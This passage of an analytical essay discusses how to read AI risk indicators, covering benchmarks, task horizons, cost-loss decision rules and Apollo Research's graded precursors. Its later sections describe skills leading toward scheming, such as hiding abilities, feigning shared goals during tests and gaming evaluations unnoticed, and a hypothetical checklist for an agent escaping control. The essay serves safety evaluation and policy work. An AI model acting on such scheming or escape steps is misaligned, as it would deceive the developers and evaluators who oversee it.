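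Anyone who took the 0.50% score on ARC-AGI-3 in March as evidence that AGI was still far away also had to reconsider within six months.

### Task length as a minimum and as a target

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by testing models on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to their success rates.

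Analysts can treat the horizon as a minimum requirement. Ryan Greenblatt relied partly on outside measurements of task length when he concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 could not replace a junior AI researcher. Research projects often last for weeks, so a model that usually fails at day-long tasks is unlikely to complete one alone. The argument is weaker if people or software can divide the project into short tasks and check each result. It is therefore stronger against the claim that AI can fully automate research than against the claim that AI already speeds it up.

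The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses the horizon in a more demanding way, by setting a level at which it expects AI to be able to automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut the horizon he requires from three years to one. If the horizon doubled every four months, that change would bring his expected date forward by about six months without any model becoming more capable.

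The change doesn't affect a claim about the minimum. A model with a five-hour horizon is far below both one year and three, so it can't yet automate coding under either requirement. An analyst who uses the horizon as a minimum needs to show only that the true requirement is well above the model's current level, while one who uses it as a target has to say what the requirement is and why a model that reaches it would have everything else the job needs.

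The right success rate is also uncertain. A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year, would still fail about one time in ten on a 300-hour task if it had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work. Whether a company could rely on such a model depends on how easily people could notice its mistakes and how serious they would be. The measured tasks may also be tidier than real projects. Without past cases of fully automated coding, forecasters can't check which horizon is enough.

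### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

When an AI system passes a milestone and sceptics say it still isn't AGI, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. The sceptics can reply that they only ever considered the milestone necessary for AGI, not sufficient. This reply is logical, but it is easy to invent after the fact.

The sceptics have a good defence on ARC-AGI-3, because Donkers said before Astra's release that a perfect result would not mean AGI. Their defence is weaker for the first version of the benchmark. Chollet wrote that he and his colleagues had said the same thing dozens of times that year, but he wrote this when announcing o3's score. The name "ARC-AGI" probably also encouraged people to expect more from a pass.

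ARC Prize has also made changes that helped the models. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it promised to use no harness for official scores, and it later added the Provider Adapter results to its leaderboard. It also admitted that it was wrong when it predicted before the launch that AI might need many more actions than people even on games it could solve.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target by definition, which requires new tests as AI improves. This is sensible for a research programme, but critics can still reasonably complain that it leaves unclear what would be enough to show that AI has reached AGI. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, so one possible answer is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find such a task. But people might fail to find one because they haven't looked hard enough.

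Passing a necessary milestone can still be evidence of AGI. Suppose a sceptic gives a new system a 5% chance of being AGI and is certain that AGI would pass the test. If the sceptic thinks one in ten systems short of AGI would also pass, a pass should raise the estimate to about 34%. If they think nine in ten would, it should raise the estimate to only about 5.5%. A sceptic who assumed one in ten before the test and nine in ten afterwards has moved the goalposts, even if they always called the milestone necessary.

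To settle such a dispute, both sides would have to write down several things before the result:

- what they mean by AGI, and whether passing is necessary for it, sufficient, or neither;
- the score that counts as a pass, and the harness, tools and number of attempts allowed;
- how likely a system short of AGI is to pass;
- which other abilities AGI would need, and what evidence would show that a system has them.

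ARC Prize published a definition of AGI, a scoring rule and a rule about harnesses, and Donkers said that passing was not sufficient. There is much less on record about how surprising it would be if a system short of AGI passed, or about which further tests would be sufficient.

People who expect AGI soon should make the same commitments. Someone who would treat 99.9% as strong evidence of AGI should have been willing to treat 0.50% as strong evidence against it, and should have named the harness before seeing either score. Similarly, Kokotajlo had good reason to state his requirement as a number, because others can now see that he cut it by a factor of three and ask whether his reasons justify the change.

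## How does confusing the two cause false reassurance and false alarm?

People are falsely reassured when they look for a sign of danger, don't find it, and conclude that there is no danger. For example, if novices with LLMs had completed the virus workflow far more often than novices without them, the trial by Hong and colleagues would have been strong evidence that the models were dangerous. They didn't, so a reader might conclude that the models were safe. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. With T for a sufficient trigger and D for danger, it runs:

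if T, then D; T is absent; therefore D is absent.

False alarms come from the opposite mistake, affirming the consequent. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, partly because the model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. Some catastrophic cyberattacks would require this ability, but a reader who concludes that one is coming has forgotten about the attacker, OpenAI's safeguards and the target's defences. With N for a necessary precursor, the mistake runs:

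D only if N; N is present; therefore D is present.

Both mistakes exaggerate real evidence. In the earlier worked example, the absence of the near-sufficient trigger lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 7.3%, and the presence of the near-necessary precursor raised it from 10% to 26%. Someone who reads these results as 0% and 100% has the direction of each change right but greatly overstates its size.

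### Other routes and missing conditions

Evaluators can easily mistake evidence that a model can't take one route to a harmful outcome for evidence that it can't cause the outcome at all. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains that several combinations of abilities can usually enable a model to carry out a threat, and the model needs only one of them. For example, a model that can't exploit software flaws might still get into a company's network by phishing. If taking over the network then requires moving from machine to machine, only an inability to do that would block both routes.

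Regulators could make the same mistake if they used general ability to decide which models to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance on broad benchmarks, but cautions that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. A specialized biology model may be able to help an expert without the broad ability that a chatbot may need to guide a novice through laboratory work.

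Treating a complete set of known precursors as sufficient is also a mistake. Suppose a team lists six abilities that an AI agent would need to escape its developer's control, finds that a model has all six, and announces that the model will escape. The team chose each ability because escape would be impossible without it, but that doesn't show the six are enough together. The model might also need an ability that nobody listed, a weakness in the developer's security, or an inclination to leave. If just two such conditions remained, each with an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of escape would be 25%.

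Irregular's method could lead to this mistake, because a model counts as posing a risk once it meets any one set of minimum requirements. This is a reasonable way to decide what to guard against, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast.

### When it makes sense to act on a precursor

A company can tighten its safeguards when a precursor appears without mistaking it for a trigger. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, includes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". An alert means that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. The alert is meant to leave time for a response, so it can be useful even if the model never reaches that level.

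Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on the probability of danger. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss that a measure would avert if it is, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the developer pays C whether or not the model is dangerous. The measure is therefore worth taking when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

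Meteorologists use this rule for weather warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable about the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. If six villagers each lose an hour of work worth $10, responding costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his warnings could then be false.

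For an AI model, suppose a developer is considering three measures, each of which would avert a loss of 100 that the others would not. Monitoring accounts for suspicious requests costs 2, limiting detailed biology help to vetted users costs 10, and postponing the release costs 50. They are worth taking above probabilities of 2%, 10% and 50% respectively. The readings from the worked example then support different responses:

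| Reading | Probability of danger | Monitor accounts (cost 2) | Vet users (cost 10) | Postpone release (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor absent | 0.8% | No | No | No |
| Trigger absent | 7.3% | Yes | No | No |
| Precursor present | 26% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trigger present | 77% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Models without the trigger are still dangerous often enough to justify monitoring. Of 1,000 such models, 961 would lack the trigger, and 70 of those would be dangerous. Monitoring all 961 would cost 1,922 and avert a loss of 7,000. Vetting the users of the 365 models with the precursor would cost 3,650 and avert a loss of 9,500, although 270 of those models are harmless. The policy would be right even though most of these precautions would be unnecessary.

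If a measure would prevent only half the loss, the minimum probability that justifies taking it doubles. People may also disagree about p, like the two analysts described earlier, who drew estimates of 0.8% and 11% from the same failed test. They would disagree about monitoring and vetting, but both would think that postponing the release cost too much.

### Four indicators, read two ways

In this hypothetical case, a developer has four results for a new model. The first two concern the danger in the worked example.

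| Indicator | Result | Wrong reading | Better reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting test, a near-necessary precursor for novices making a virus | Passed | The model will enable a novice to make a virus, so we must postpone the release. | One obstacle is gone. On this result alone, the probability of danger is 26%, so we should monitor accounts and vet users. |
| Supervised trial with novices, a near-sufficient trigger | No clear benefit from the model | The model doesn't help novices, so we can drop the biology safeguards. | This is weak reassurance. Together with the first result, it leaves a probability of about 20%, so we should keep both measures. |
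| Exploit-writing test, a precursor for one route into a company's network | Failed | The model is no threat to company networks. | The model can't use the route that requires exploits, but we still need to test phishing. |
| Checklist of six abilities that an AI agent would need to escape | All present | The model is about to escape. | We have lost six reasons to think it can't. We should restrict its permissions and look for conditions missing from the list. |

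The 20% figure assumes that errors in the troubleshooting test and the trial are independent. At that probability, both wrong readings lead to a net loss. Postponing the release would cost 50 to avert an expected loss of 20, while dropping the other two measures would save 12 but add 40 to the expected loss.

The wrong readings also contradict one another, so people can pick whichever suits them. A manager who wants to release the model can cite the trial and the exploit-writing test, while a critic can cite the troubleshooting test and the checklist.

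### Labelling indicators before the results arrive

A developer can make these mistakes harder by labelling each indicator with its claimed logic, route, scope and expiry date. For the troubleshooting test, the label might say:

- Logic: near-necessary precursor. We expect 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones to pass.
- Route: a novice builds a virus with the model's help. The test doesn't cover trained groups or the theft of a finished pathogen.
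- Scope: this version of the model, with the tools we tested, as released to the public.
- Expiry: six months from now, or sooner if the model or its tools change.

An all-clear for a public release may not apply inside the company, where staff may have access to a more capable model with fewer safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that many leading developers use their safety policies to classify systems they release, and recommends extending those policies to systems that their own staff use.

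An expiry date also prompts the developer to ask whether it is still measuring the right thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to plan for replacing a metric as well as changing its threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the computing power used in training as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Early regulations used it to decide which models to cover.

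Before testing, the developer should also write down what it will conclude from each possible result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that would have developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Developers would also state what evidence would show their overall conclusion to be wrong, and whether they registered this in advance.

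Developers were not doing this consistently in early 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, which was published after them. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. One of these comparisons is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

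Each precursor test should also come with a harder test to run if the model passes, such as a limit eval or a more demanding version of the same task. Reed and colleagues give an example in which the easier version may have hidden progress. On a virology test with one correct answer per question, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a version in which models had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

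The harder test is most valuable when its result could change the response. If a model in the worked example passes the troubleshooting test, its 26% chance of being dangerous is too low to justify postponing the release. If the two tests' errors are independent, a positive result in the novice trial would raise that chance to about 91%, and a negative one would lower it to about 20%. The decision to postpone would therefore depend on the trial's result. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, uses a similar sequence. It starts with preliminary evaluations that need few resources and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

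### Apollo Research's zones short of a red line

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming and other dangers, has proposed a detailed system of graded precursors. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) notes that developers often tell outsiders about a dangerous capability only when they release the model, or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's system card in August. The paper argues that developers should report progress well before a model reaches a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

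They would do this by breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", a concept adapted from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents unfold. A precursory capability is a "but for" skill, without which the later action would be impossible. In their analogy, a burglar who wants to empty a vault needs to be a skilled locksmith. That requires skill with tools and knowledge of locks, which in turn require being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

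Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead towards the red line, using scheming as their example. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about how people can affect it. It can then reason about their oversight and about pursuing its own goals covertly, and later about the need to undermine that oversight. Closer to the red line, it can actually pursue goals covertly, hide its abilities and pretend during tests to share its developers' goals. It can then do these things under strong oversight, and finally game evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix present the list as an illustration and recommend a fuller version that shows how the skills depend on each other.

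To put the zones to use, they recommend that developers report a precursory capability to a government AI safety institute when they first find it, before release. The institute should protect the information more strictly as a model gets closer to the red line, and classify it if necessary. Institutes in different countries should also share these warnings with each other.

The proposal explains the logic of its indicators more clearly than most. But a skill in an early zone may be very weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models can reason about themselves, just as many people who are good with tools are not burglars. A developer that reported every such skill would produce many uninformative warnings. Skills in the later zones should be stronger evidence, since fewer harmless models are likely to have them.

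The burglar example also illustrates the mistakes about routes and complete lists. A burglar who bribes a guard for the combination doesn't need to be a locksmith, so locksmithing is necessary only for burglars who pick the lock. A locksmith with every skill on the list may not want to rob anyone. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes each skill as one that "may bring us closer" to unacceptable risk, which is accurate as long as readers don't infer that the risk is close.

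In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) extends the proposal to developers' own policies. He would replace their capability thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities, paired with safety cases. A developer that found one of these capabilities would have to pause development or deployment only if it also couldn't make a solid case that the model was safe. This guards against false alarm because the developer would check the remaining conditions after finding a precursor, rather than assume they were met.

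Pistillo considers the objections that any such list would be incomplete, that experts would disagree about it, and that models would improve too quickly. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He replies that developers could start with the parts they agree on, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and develop the formal standard later.

That reply works better for an incomplete list than for a disputed one. If a model lacks even one skill that scheming requires, it can't scheme, however many other skills the list omits. But if experts disagree about whether the skill is required, its absence may not rule out scheming. The review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case suggests that such disagreements will be common. The safety case treated stealth as necessary for severe harm, and the reviewers doubted that it is.

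### Do repeated alarms wear people out?

Following the cost-loss rule means acting on fairly small probabilities, so it will produce many false alarms. In the worked example, 74% of the models with the precursor are harmless. Critics can reasonably worry that staff, users and governments will start to ignore the warnings. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

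Computer security teams already have this problem. Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events, about 99% of its alarms are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists three signs of alert fatigue: too many alerts that nobody investigates, too many false positives, and analysts who become less accurate as a shift goes on.

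A developer that releases a few major models a year is more like a weather service than a security team, because it occasionally warns the same people about something serious. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of residents of the southeastern United States, about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, close to the figure in the worked example. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different rates of false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes them as finding strong evidence that more false alarms in an area lead to more deaths and injuries. But earlier research had found little sign of this effect, and the Society for Risk Analysis's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* still describes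 the evidence on how false alarms affect trust as unclear.

Roulston and Smith show how much the effect could matter. Suppose forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, protection costs almost nothing, and forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds t. If everyone obeyed, the best value of t would be close to zero. But suppose only a fraction t of people respond, because warnings at a lower threshold are more often false. The average loss averted is then proportional to

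t × (1 − t²)

which is greatest when t is about 58%. By contrast, when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold reduces the total cost by less than 5%. Warnings of AI catastrophe may be closer to this case, because confident forecasts of one are presumably rare.

Raising the threshold makes most sense for warnings that depend on the public responding. A developer can monitor accounts or improve its security without asking anyone else to act, so it can respond to a precursor at a low probability and reserve public alarms for stronger evidence. It can still be open about the precursor. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency can reduce scepticism, and the Society for Risk Analysis describes research by LeClerc and Joslyn in which weather warnings worked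 best when they included a probability. "We think there is a one in four chance that this model is dangerous, so we are vetting users" can still be credible if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Do graded labels invite delay?

If there are several zones before the red line, a developer under commercial pressure can always say that the serious zone is still ahead. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes this easier. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared climate catastrophe. When participants didn't know where the threshold was or how bad the catastrophe would be, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

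However, a single red line may cause even longer delays, because it requires nothing of the developer until a model reaches it. Grades are useful if each one commits the developer to something new. For example, an early grade could commit the developer to start building the safeguards that take longest. Critics would be right to be suspicious of a label such as "elevated concern" that comes with no action, budget or deadline.

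Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans before a crisis. Each organization would specify the threshold at which it will act, what it will do and what resources it has set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps between the plans. An organization could also post a bond and lose the money if it failed to act once its threshold was met.

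Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist such a system, because written triggers limit managers' discretion and reveal their trade-offs. A bond would also give a company a reason to avoid finding that a model had met the threshold. The registry would therefore work better if someone other than the developer ran the test or checked the result.
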